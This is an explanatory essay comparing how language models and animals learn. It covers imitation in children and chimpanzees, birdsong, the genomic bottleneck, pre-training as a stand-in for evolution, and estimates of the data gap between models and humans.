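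People also predict words. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein, Uri Hasson and colleagues reported on nine epilepsy patients who listened to a half-hour podcast while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Using the internal activity of the language model GPT-2, the researchers could predict some of the brain's response to a word before the speaker began to say it. They also found that the brain responded more strongly to words to which the model had given a low probability. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues had reported that models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match brain recordings more closely.

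Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argue that such a match does not show that the brain works by predicting words. Learning to predict may give a model features of language useful for many purposes, and a brain could have acquired the same features in another way. They found that models whose features transferred well to other language tasks also fitted brain data well. Neighbouring words are also related, so brain activity before a word may partly reflect the words already heard. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, sees no strong analogy between a transformer and a brain beyond simple artificial neurons and the signals between them. The recordings are good evidence that listeners anticipate words, but they do not show how much of a child's language comes from doing so.

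### Why it is hard for an animal to copy an action

A child who watches someone tie a shoelace sees the fingers move but not the signals that the person's brain sends to the muscles. Her own hands are also smaller and in a different position. Psychologists use the term "correspondence problem" for the task of turning what one sees or hears into matching movements, and *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* notes that they still disagree about how people solve it.

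Dupoux and colleagues describe two solutions, which they call goal imitation and action imitation. The learner can try to bring about the same result by any means, or she can work out which of her own movements correspond to the ones she saw. For example, someone who sees a friend open a jar by running the lid under hot water might copy the goal by hitting the lid with a spoon, or copy the action by holding the lid under the hot tap.

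Roboticists often avoid the problem by having a person operate the robot remotely, so that the recording contains the exact commands the robot should send to its motors. A language model also avoids it, because the recorded actions and the model's own outputs are tokens from the same vocabulary. Behaviour cloning in this exact form is rare or absent among animals, and Sutton is right that a child gets no such targets for her muscles. But behaviour cloning is so rare in animals partly because they have no access to these targets, and they might still benefit from them if they did.

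### Do newborns imitate?

When Patel suggested that children start by imitating, Sutton asked about the first six months. For decades, many psychologists would have answered that babies imitate almost from birth. The main evidence was a 1977 study by Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of its experiments, in which an adult showed babies aged 12 to 17 days a blank face for 90 seconds. The adult then stuck out their tongue, opened their mouth or pushed out their lips four times in 15 seconds, and gave the baby 20 seconds to respond. Six students watched the videos without knowing which face the baby had seen, and ranked the faces by how likely the baby was to be copying each one. Meltzoff and Moore concluded that the babies could copy.

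A much larger study, *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016), found no clear evidence of imitation in 106 babies tested at one, three, six and nine weeks. Each time, the babies saw nine gestures and two moving objects, including a spoon poking out of a tube. They stuck out their tongues about as often at a happy or sad face as at an adult sticking out a tongue. If the researchers had used only an open mouth for comparison, as many earlier studies did, they would have found apparent imitation of tongues at one and nine weeks. In 14 of the 36 combinations of gesture and age, babies made the gesture more often in response to the same gesture than to at least one of the alternatives, but they never made it more often than in response to every alternative.

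Thirteen researchers who study newborn imitation replied that the failed replication was due to details of its method. Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, tested that idea by combining 336 results from 26 papers. They found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. None of the 13 features of method they examined explained why some studies found the effect and others did not, but the researchers' institution did. Either some laboratories do something important that nobody has identified, or the effect comes from flexible choices in collecting and analysing data. Several members of the Davis and Redshaw team had also run the failed replication, so they were not neutral either. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, reported that 42 babies in their first days of life copied head and finger movements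 as well as tongue movements.

The evidence leans towards Sutton here. Oostenbroek and colleagues think imitation may begin nearer six to eight months. Virginia Slaughter, one of them, suggested to HealthDay (2016) that babies learn it by watching adults imitate them, which would show a baby what her own expression looks like. Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, giving four-month-olds extra experience of their own faces in a mirror. This increased activity in brain areas concerned with movement and touch, but the babies did not mimic faces more than before.

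### Children copy steps that chimpanzees skip

A few years later, children copy more faithfully than any other ape. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) is the classic demonstration. It tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. Each watched an adult use a stick to get a reward out of a box. The adult first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then opened a door at the front and pulled the reward out. One version of the box was opaque and the other was clear, so anyone watching the clear one could see that the step at the top did nothing.

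The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when the box was opaque, but skipped it when the box was clear and they could see what the step did. Those who started with the clear box mostly kept skipping the step with the opaque one, so they had probably carried over what they had learned. The children copied the step with both boxes. In a pilot, some had said they thought copying was the point of the game. For the main test, the experimenter therefore told the children to get the sticker however they liked and left the room, but a hidden camera showed that they still copied the step.

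Other results suggest that children pay attention to what the adult meant to do, so this copying may not be poor reasoning. In an earlier study by Stephen Want and Paul Harris, the demonstrator said "Oops" after a useless action, and three-year-olds left that action out. A child who assumes that an adult has reasons for a deliberate step will sometimes waste effort on a puzzle box, but she will also learn useful steps whose purpose she could not have worked out.

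Other experiments show a similar difference. Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005), in *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*, showed some chimpanzees and children the movements for opening a tube that stayed shut, and showed others only the opened tube. The chimpanzees mainly reproduced the result, while the children often reproduced the movements. Clay and Tennie (2018), in *Is Overimitation a Uniquely Human Phenomenon?*, found that children aged three to five readily copied visibly useless actions, but none of the 46 bonobos did.

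The difference may be one of degree. At a sanctuary in Zambia, a female chimpanzee began wearing a blade of grass in her ear in 2010, and seven others in her group started doing the same. More than a decade later the habit appeared in a second group, where six of the eight chimpanzees also let grass dangle from their behinds. According to Utrecht University's *A pointless fashion trend?* (2025), the two groups had the same caretakers, who sometimes cleaned their own ears with grass or matchsticks. The spread of the habit makes copying likely, though nobody controlled what each animal saw. The chimpanzees could also have copied where the grass goes without copying the exact movements used to put it there.

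### A tune to copy and thousands of attempts

An animal can also combine imitation with trial and error. *Correctness is its own reward* explains that a young male zebra finch first memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises alone until he can reproduce it. Nautilus reports that he may sing it up to 10,000 times a day. Nobody rewards him with food for a good attempt, so he must be comparing his own singing with the song he remembers.

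Dopamine appears to signal the result of that comparison. Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, found that dopamine in a young bird's brain tracks how good his singing is for that stage of learning. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, reached a similar conclusion. Adrienne Fairhall, who worked on that study, said in the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025) that the song changes in the direction dopamine indicates, and that the bird's expectation is based on many past attempts. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports causal evidence that young finches with depleted dopamine in the relevant area copy their tutor's song badly.

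The finch therefore uses the tutor's song as a goal and finds the muscle commands by RL. Sutton allowed for something like this in children, saying that infants may want to make the same sounds as adults but have no examples of the movements that produce them. Babies' early babble doesn't resemble the speech around them, and even babies with hearing loss produce it. But the finch would have nothing to practise towards without the tutor, so his song is a clear case of imitation, even if no basic process of imitation produces it.

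Some animals teach, too. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe reported in 2006 that adult meerkats bring young pups dead scorpions, then live ones with the sting removed, and finally intact ones. The adults judge a pup's age by its begging calls. When the researchers played older pups' calls near a group with young pups, the adults brought more live prey. The adults provide safe practice and let the pup work out how to handle a scorpion, which is closer to designing a reinforcement learning curriculum than to supplying correct answers.

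### How much of human skill is copied?

Patel took his main counterexample from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making bait and finding the animal to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. No single person could reason out all of this. In Henrich's view, as Patel describes it, each generation has to copy its elders, perhaps with small changes, and the improvements build up over many lifetimes. Under these conditions, it makes sense to copy even steps that seem pointless, because the reason for them may be invisible or long forgotten.

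Sutton said he sees this the same way, but he still regards such copying as a small addition. He considers language a thin veneer and believes that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He sees school as a late and unusual exception and a poor basis for a theory of learning. Patel replied that no other animal has gone to the moon or made a semiconductor, so the thing to explain is how people differ from other animals.

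They are measuring the cultural layer in different ways. It is thin measured by the years of evolution behind it or the number of species that have it, but most of a person's algebra comes from it. General-purpose reasoning depends on many methods that people learn from others, such as written arithmetic and controlled experiments, and squirrels have none of them. Sutton's stronger point is that people add culture to an animal's existing ability to act in the world, while a language model gets the written part of culture first. Biology shows that the human order works, but it cannot establish whether the language model's order also works.

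### Passing on knowledge and discovering it

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik accept that imitation matters. They compare language models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have found out. Their objection is that children also discover things, by forming ideas about causes and testing them.

In one test, participants had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a teapot with a round base, and a stove. On problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the suitable object 85% of the time and adults 95%, while five language models ranged from 8% to 75%. The models did about as well as people when asked only which object went best with the usual tool. Another test used a machine that lights up when certain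 blocks are on it. Children who play with the machine can work out whether it needs one special block or a combination, but language models of the time had trouble working out the correct causal rule even when given a description of the evidence.

The best model in the tool test already scored within ten percentage points of the children, and the wide spread in scores suggested that the weakness was due more to particular models than to learning from text. Models have since found new mathematical proofs, so they now do more than pass on what people know. But those models were also trained with reinforcement learning and often had tools to check their work, so they could try things and see the results, which Gopnik and Sutton both say discovery requires.

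## Is pre-training a substitute for evolution?

Sutton compares language models with animals as learners, but evolution has already shaped a newborn animal's brain, while an untrained network starts with random weights. Karpathy thinks pre-training makes up part of this difference.

### Ghosts and animals

On 1 October 2025, Karpathy answered Sutton's interview with a blog post, "Animals vs Ghosts". Its central passage, which the blogger lnebres reproduces in *speaking with ghosts*, describes language models as "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". Karpathy calls them ghosts because they come from imitating what people wrote, not from evolution. *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, an online account of his career, quotes his suggestion that ghosts may relate to animals as planes do to birds.

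Karpathy gave more of the reasoning to Patel later that month. The newborn zebra from his essay can't have learned to run by trial and error, because random muscle twitches would take far too long to produce a gallop. This is the cold-start problem, in which a learner that acts at random almost never earns a reward. Karpathy had run into it at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys at random, rewards were too rare, and the project made no progress. Developers now build such agents on language models, and the agents are far more competent.

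Karpathy calls pre-training "crappy evolution" because it is a practical substitute for the real process. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, but engineers can train a network on the documents on the internet. He thinks that predicting this text both stores knowledge in the network and builds general machinery, such as in-context learning. He would like to keep the machinery, which he calls the cognitive core, and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects that models rely on what they remember and do badly when they have to go beyond it.

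He also told Patel that people use RL mainly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. The dopamine experiments show that animals use reward to learn about lights and tones as well as movements, so the claim is too strong for animals in general. But those experiments didn't test human problem solving, which was what he had in mind.

### Why the genome cannot list the connections

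Patel objected that a genome is too small to do what pre-training does. DNA has four letters, so each base pair carries at most two bits, and the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs:

$$3\times10^{9} \times 2 = 6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 750\ \text{megabytes}$$

This is roughly the capacity of an old compact disc, as *Lost in translation* points out. Patel gives a figure of 3 gigabytes, both in the interview and in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, but that counts a full byte for each base pair and so overstates the information fourfold. The smaller number makes his objection stronger.

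Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimated what a full list of the brain's connections would take. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, because $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$. The list therefore needs

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at one bit per connection, the genome would be some 17,000 times too small.

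The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons, so a grid that marks every possible connection has about 91,000 entries of one bit each. Its genome can hold around 200 million bits, enough to store the whole wiring diagram two thousand times over, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

Developers copy a language model's weights exactly. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much as the human genome. Evolution has drawn on far more experience than any training run, but it can pass on only what fits in the genome. Patel concluded that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, but not much of the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed, saying that there must be some "miraculous compression" and that the genome encodes learning algorithms which take over after birth.

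Patel then offered a better version of the analogy, in which pre-training corresponds to evolution and a single conversation corresponds to a lifetime. Pre-training also produces a learning algorithm, since the resulting models can learn from their input. The lifetime is very short, however, because the next conversation starts over.

A genome too small to list the brain's connections can still hold instructions for making them. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Short instructions can also produce very specific behaviour. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

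### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. If two species end up equally competent, but one is at 98% of its adult performance at birth and the other starts at 50% and needs a month of practice, the first will outcompete the second. Learning is an advantage where the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

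He calls the limited size of the genome a "genomic bottleneck" and thinks it may be an advantage. Because the genome has no room for particulars, it has to encode general rules for wiring a brain, and general rules are more likely to work in new situations. He notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have much the same wiring, which suggests that one set of rules may serve for both. He also compared training to evolution six years before Karpathy did. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and a lifetime's learning, so he thought "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

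Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with two neural networks. A large network did a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a much smaller one represented the genome. The small network took binary labels for two neurons in the large network and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, and rebuilt the large network from the small one's approximation. They repeated this cycle until the rebuilt network did well before any training of its own.

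| Task | Weights in the full network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10% on either task. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the rebuilt weights for the digit task, performance fell to that level, so the small network had encoded more than the general range of the weights.

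The method also worked for reinforcement learning. In a simulation of a two-legged "cheetah" that has to run forward, ordinary networks often found odd solutions, such as making it tumble along on its head. Networks rebuilt from a genome about a fifth of their size made it run normally from the first attempt. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the rebuilt networks adapted much faster than networks with directly copied weights, because the odd solutions no longer worked and the copied networks had to unlearn them. This is the study's best support for Zador's view that a bottleneck favours general solutions.

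But compression did not make the networks learn faster. On the photographs, a rebuilt network started at a higher level, then improved along the same curve as a network that had reached that level from scratch. Moving to a new task gave mixed results. A network rebuilt from digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a fresh one, while a network rebuilt from photographs learned house numbers as quickly as one with all its weights copied over. A good start and an ability to learn quickly are evidently separate, and an animal may inherit both.

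The experiment shows that a small genome can encode a lot of ability, but not how evolution found such a genome. The researchers used what each network had learned to improve the genome directly, whereas what a parent learns doesn't change the DNA it passes on.

### Rewards, losses and core concepts

A genome could also specify what a brain tries to learn. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher, told Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025) that he suspects the field has neglected this possibility. Language models train on one simple loss function, while evolution may have built many for different parts of the brain and stages of development. Together, these would amount to a curriculum.

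He draws on a theory by Byrnes, which divides the brain into a learning part, including the cortex, and an older steering part with inborn responses. For example, a person flinches when a small, dark thing skitters towards them. The flinch needs only crude vision and a fixed circuit. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from whatever information is in the cortex at the time. Soon the word "spider" is enough to set off the prediction, so an inborn reaction can become linked to ideas that the genome could not have specified in advance.

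Such a scheme would fit in the genome. Patel observed that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them take up little space. Marblestone also cites recent surveys of cell types in the mouse brain, which found many more unusual types in the steering regions than in the cortex. He takes this as a sign that evolution produced detailed inborn circuits but a repeating, general design in the cortex. But the surveys count cell types and don't show what the circuits do, and Marblestone calls the whole idea a hunch.

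The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks infants begin with a few core systems of knowledge about things like objects and agents. If so, a baby would not have to learn that a ball is one solid thing that still exists when it is behind a sofa, or that people act for reasons.

A system that already has concepts like these learns faster. In a discussion with Byrnes on the forum LessWrong, one user pointed to a system whose designers had built in ideas of objects, physics, agents and goals. It learned simple video games with nearly as little practice as people need. Another user described a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the things that players normally recognise in a platform game, for example by drawing meaningful objects as plain blocks. Each change slowed people down, and when the researchers masked the main cues about objects together, the time to finish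 rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Most of the changes had little effect on an RL program that played a smaller version, because it had started without any knowledge that, for example, ladders can be climbed.

Adults learn about ladders and keys during their lives, though, so the game shows how much a prior helps but not how much of it is inborn. To find that out, researchers need a learner whose experience they control from birth.

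### Chicks that have seen one object

Newborn chicks are suitable because they walk on their first day and need no parental care. According to *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021), chicks that grow up with a single object can pick it out from a background, recognise it from new angles and remember it when it is out of sight.

Justin Wood tested whether newly hatched chicks could recognise an object from new angles. The chicks hatched in darkness, and each spent its first week alone in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, one wall showed that object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. Chicks treat the first object they see as a parent, so Wood measured which wall each chick stayed near. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new ranges of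 viewpoint. This task is hard because a change of angle can alter the image more than a change of object does.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained artificial networks in a simulation of the same environment. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around in it and recorded 80,000 images from its point of view, or a little over two hours at ten images a second. They used these images, without labels, to train vision transformers, which work on patches of an image much as a language model works on tokens. Training made the network's internal representations of images within 300 milliseconds of each other more alike, and made those of other images less alike.

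To test the networks, the researchers froze them and added a simple classifier that learned to tell the two objects apart. The networks did as well as the chicks or better, and networks that had seen no images did worst. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) had already reported a similar result for convolutional networks, whose design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together. Vision transformers succeeded without that assumption built in.

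The comparison somewhat favors the networks. In the main test, the classifier trained on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, whereas each chick had seen only one object from one range, without labels. But the networks still matched the chicks when the classifier trained on only one range, and a version that used no labels did better than chance.

These results weaken the claim that an animal must inherit a concept of objects to recognise them. Chicks may still inherit one, since there may be more than one way to solve the task, and the results cover only recognition, not a chick's memory for hidden objects. The networks also started with a built-in assumption, because their training rule treats things seen a moment apart as usually the same thing. That assumption is true of the physical world and can be written in a line or two. A genome has plenty of room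 for something that short, so the result fits Marblestone's view rather well.

Pandey and colleagues also question what counts as little data. If a visual system learns from a new image every 100 milliseconds, a newborn that is awake half the time gets about 430,000 images on its first day. A chick with only one object to look at therefore still gets plenty of images, though they vary very little.

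### Practice on patterns before language

If evolution supplies something small and general, developers might be able to give a language model a similar start before it reads any text. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this with meaningless moving patterns in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its neighbours. They used a 12 × 12 grid with ten possible states per cell. For each sequence, they made a new rule from a small network with random weights, ran it for many steps and kept the result only if a standard file compressor could not shrink it below half its size. Each block of four cells became one token.

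The model then learned to predict the next token, just as it would with text. Because every sequence followed its own rule, memorising rules was little use, and the model had to infer each new one from the earlier steps. After 164 million of these tokens, the researchers reset the layers tied to the automaton's vocabulary, kept the rest and began ordinary pre-training.

When later trained on text, models that had started with the automata matched an ordinary model's final performance with up to 1.6 times less training, and their perplexity was usually 4% to 6% lower. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser as uncertain as the model is. Surprisingly, starting with the automata also led to 5% lower perplexity than starting with ordinary web text, even when the web text stage had nearly ten times as many tokens (1.6 billion).

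Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, since resetting them after the first stage did the most damage. Keeping the MLP layers hurt later training on general web text, presumably because they had stored details of the automata. The gains on reasoning tests were modest. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Lee and colleagues suggest that text leads a network to learn shallow patterns first, early in training, whereas each automaton requires it to infer a hidden rule.

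*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) casts serious doubt on how much this matters. It repeated one of the experiments with a model of 400 million weights. Training first on automata improved the model's perplexity by 5.4%, less than the 8.6% that Lee and colleagues had reported for their best model of that size. Changing only the size of the random numbers that represent tokens at the start of training improved the ordinary model by 9% and left no difference between it and the model trained first on automata. The study also found that restarting the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, between two stages of text makes the final model worse. Earlier studies had restarted it in their text comparisons, which may partly explain why automata did better than web text.

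When total computing power was fixed, using some of it to train on artificial sequences never made a model better at predicting text than using all of it on text. This was true even when the model had only 100 million tokens of text and was trained on them repeatedly. Besides automata, the tests covered nested brackets and a value-lookup exercise, which resembles the abstract practice in *Procedural Pretraining*. This result therefore weakens the support that *Procedural Pretraining* gave earlier to the idea of learning procedures.

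Even with good starting values, practice on automata or brackets still helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text when it was added to the full text training. By a billion tokens the benefit had gone. Knowing a rule in advance reduces a learner's total loss by a roughly fixed amount. If it saves a million bits, that is 0.01 bits per token over 100 million tokens, but only a ten-millionth of a bit per token over 10 trillion. A small, general prior therefore helps most when data is scarce, so it is more useful to a newborn animal than to a commercial language model.

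Stern and colleagues also found that models lost their skill with the artificial sequences as soon as training on text began. Mixing the sequences into the text throughout training prevented this, but didn't significantly improve text prediction. An animal's inherited rules aren't lost in this way, because the genome stays the same while the brain learns.

### The price of the next skill

Karpathy's analogy explains why a language model needs so much data before it can do anything useful. The model has to learn a starting point that animals inherit. It can then succeed at some tasks, which gives RL something to reward. The genome's small size makes pre-training a poor copy of evolution, but pre-training can still provide a starting point in a different way.

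If models needed more data than people only because pre-training has to replace evolution, a pre-trained model should learn a new skill with about as little teaching as an adult needs. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it doesn't. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, while developers pay at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have. This spending is imperfect evidence, because companies want reliability across many users and may pay for more examples than the model needs to learn the skill. But evolution cannot explain the spending, because the model has already been through pre-training, the stage that is supposed to replace evolution.

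Byrnes made a similar point about driving on LessWrong. He accepts that a teenager's childhood counts as earlier training. But nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If anyone could, he argues, doing so would have been much easier than what the car companies have done.

The author he was answering thinks that priors and the small size of current models account for most of the gap, but agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are missing. He gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing RL method could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. Success would show that a machine can learn to drive without having a childhood first, but not that it could then learn to operate a forklift in an afternoon.

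## How much more data does a language model need than a person?

The size of the gap depends on what counts as data and on when the counting stops. Words are the easiest thing to count.

### Counting words

Patel assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 2.1\times10^{8}$$

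He rounds this to 200 million tokens and compares it with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for the leading models. (A word is about 1.3 tokens, but the estimate is too rough for that to matter.)

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) puts a child's input at 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million words by age three. *Reading Without a Reader* uses a figure of 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million.

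| Person | Language so far | Ratio to a model trained on 20 trillion tokens | Ratio to a model trained on 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 3, upper bound | 40 million words | about 400,000 | about 4 million |
| Age 13 | 100 million words | about 150,000 | about 1.5 million |
| Adult | 200 million tokens | about 100,000 | about 1 million |

A leading model is trained on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as an adult has heard and read. Both amounts are very uncertain, since one child may hear ten times as many words as another and companies rarely publish how much text they use. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) compares 10 to 100 million words in early childhood with 1 to 10 trillion for many current models, which gives a ratio between 10,000 and a million.

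These ratios don't account for differences in ability. A leading model learns medicine, tax law and dozens of languages, and no person learns all of that. *Reading Without a Reader* makes a narrower comparison, using a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. A small open model, Pythia-160m, started at chance and reached 74% after about 300 billion tokens, some 2,000 times a 13-year-old's total. But that was its whole training run, which wasn't designed to minimize the data used.

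### Do the senses make up the difference?

Children also see, hear and touch things. In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun estimated how much data reaches a four-year-old through the eyes. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, he allowed 10 bytes a second for each, and a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

$$2\times10^{6} \times 10 \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.15\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

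Ten trillion tokens at two bytes each come to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this count the child has received nearly 60 times as much data as the model.

An allowance of 10 bytes a second per fibre is probably too high. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 10 million bits a second for a whole human retina, or about 10 bits per fibre. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene. If the second eye adds a fifth more data, the four-year-old has received about 86 trillion bytes, roughly as much raw data as a 40-trillion-token training set contains.

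Raw volume is a poor measure, though, because much of what people see is repetition. Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) gives the example of someone sitting in a room staring at a computer screen, and notes that the content of an image usually comes to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a person took in one new image a second, worth 256 tokens, they would have seen about 100 billion tokens by adulthood. That is within Patel's own range for all the senses together, tens to hundreds of billions. A leading model would still have had 200 to 2,000 times as much. But the rate of one image a second is arbitrary, and ten a second would make the ratio ten times smaller.

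At the other extreme, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that people make use of only about 10 bits a second. Their first example is a fast typist:

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

A character counts as only one bit because English is so predictable. Champions who inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded take in about 12 bits a second, and professional StarCraft players take in about 10. At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in 100 years. By age 18, someone who sleeps normally would have taken in about 3.8 billion bits. Twenty trillion tokens hold about 80 trillion bits at one bit per character, so the gap is again about 20,000-fold.

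But the rate covers only information that changes the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* notes that the figure is contested. The brain might also learn from information that never affects what a person types.

Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world where edge orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of 180. Zheng and Meister calculate that even if the adaptation was perfect, the kittens learned only $\log_2(180/40) \approx 2$ bits. But this calculation confuses how much the kittens learned with how much they had to see to learn it. Identifying which of two coins is biased gives only one bit of information but may require hundreds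 of tosses, and data efficiency depends on the number of tosses.

Blind people provide better evidence. Byrnes and Patel both point out that people who are blind, or both deaf and blind, are as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. Byrnes thinks vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, although an older table of estimates reproduced in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* implies about 90%. By either estimate, people blind from birth should be much less intelligent if human intelligence comes from the quantity of sensory data.

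This is a strong argument against vision as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out all the senses. The same table lists touch at about a million bits a second, which would come to some 47 trillion bytes by adulthood, still about as much as a 20-trillion-token training set. A deafblind child also moves around, handles things and feels the results, and no natural experiment removes all of that.

Children may also get more from their data because they can choose it. In theory, a learner that picks its own questions can need exponentially fewer examples than one that doesn't. Gwern doubts that this explains much, since children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. Frank notes that parents don't usually adjust their language closely to a child's level, and that ordering training text by difficulty hasn't helped language models.

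### Sixteen years before the first driving lesson

Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, and Byrnes says 30. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is about 330 million hours, or about 11 million times Byrnes's figure for a teenager.

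If we count her earlier life as training, that adds about 93,000 waking hours by the age of 16. The ratio for Tesla then falls to about 3,600, in line with Patel's estimate of at least three to four orders of magnitude. For Waymo it falls to about 70, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. These ratios are rough, because companies don't train on every mile their cars drive. The companies also want their cars to handle rare events that a new driver has never met.

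Prior learning is therefore a large part of the driving comparison. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured its effect more directly, using the disguised platform game, in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). Players had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature, but they weren't told the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version.

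| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder takes an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background textures hide what one can stand on or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, for example with ice cream in place of a hazard | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
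| Textures hide surfaces, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Coloured blocks everywhere hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects are gone | 20 minutes | 40 |

The most general knowledge mattered most. Players coped fairly well when they couldn't tell a key from a spike, but did much worse when they couldn't tell where the objects were. The 20-minute figure for the last version is probably too low, because many people gave up, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay.

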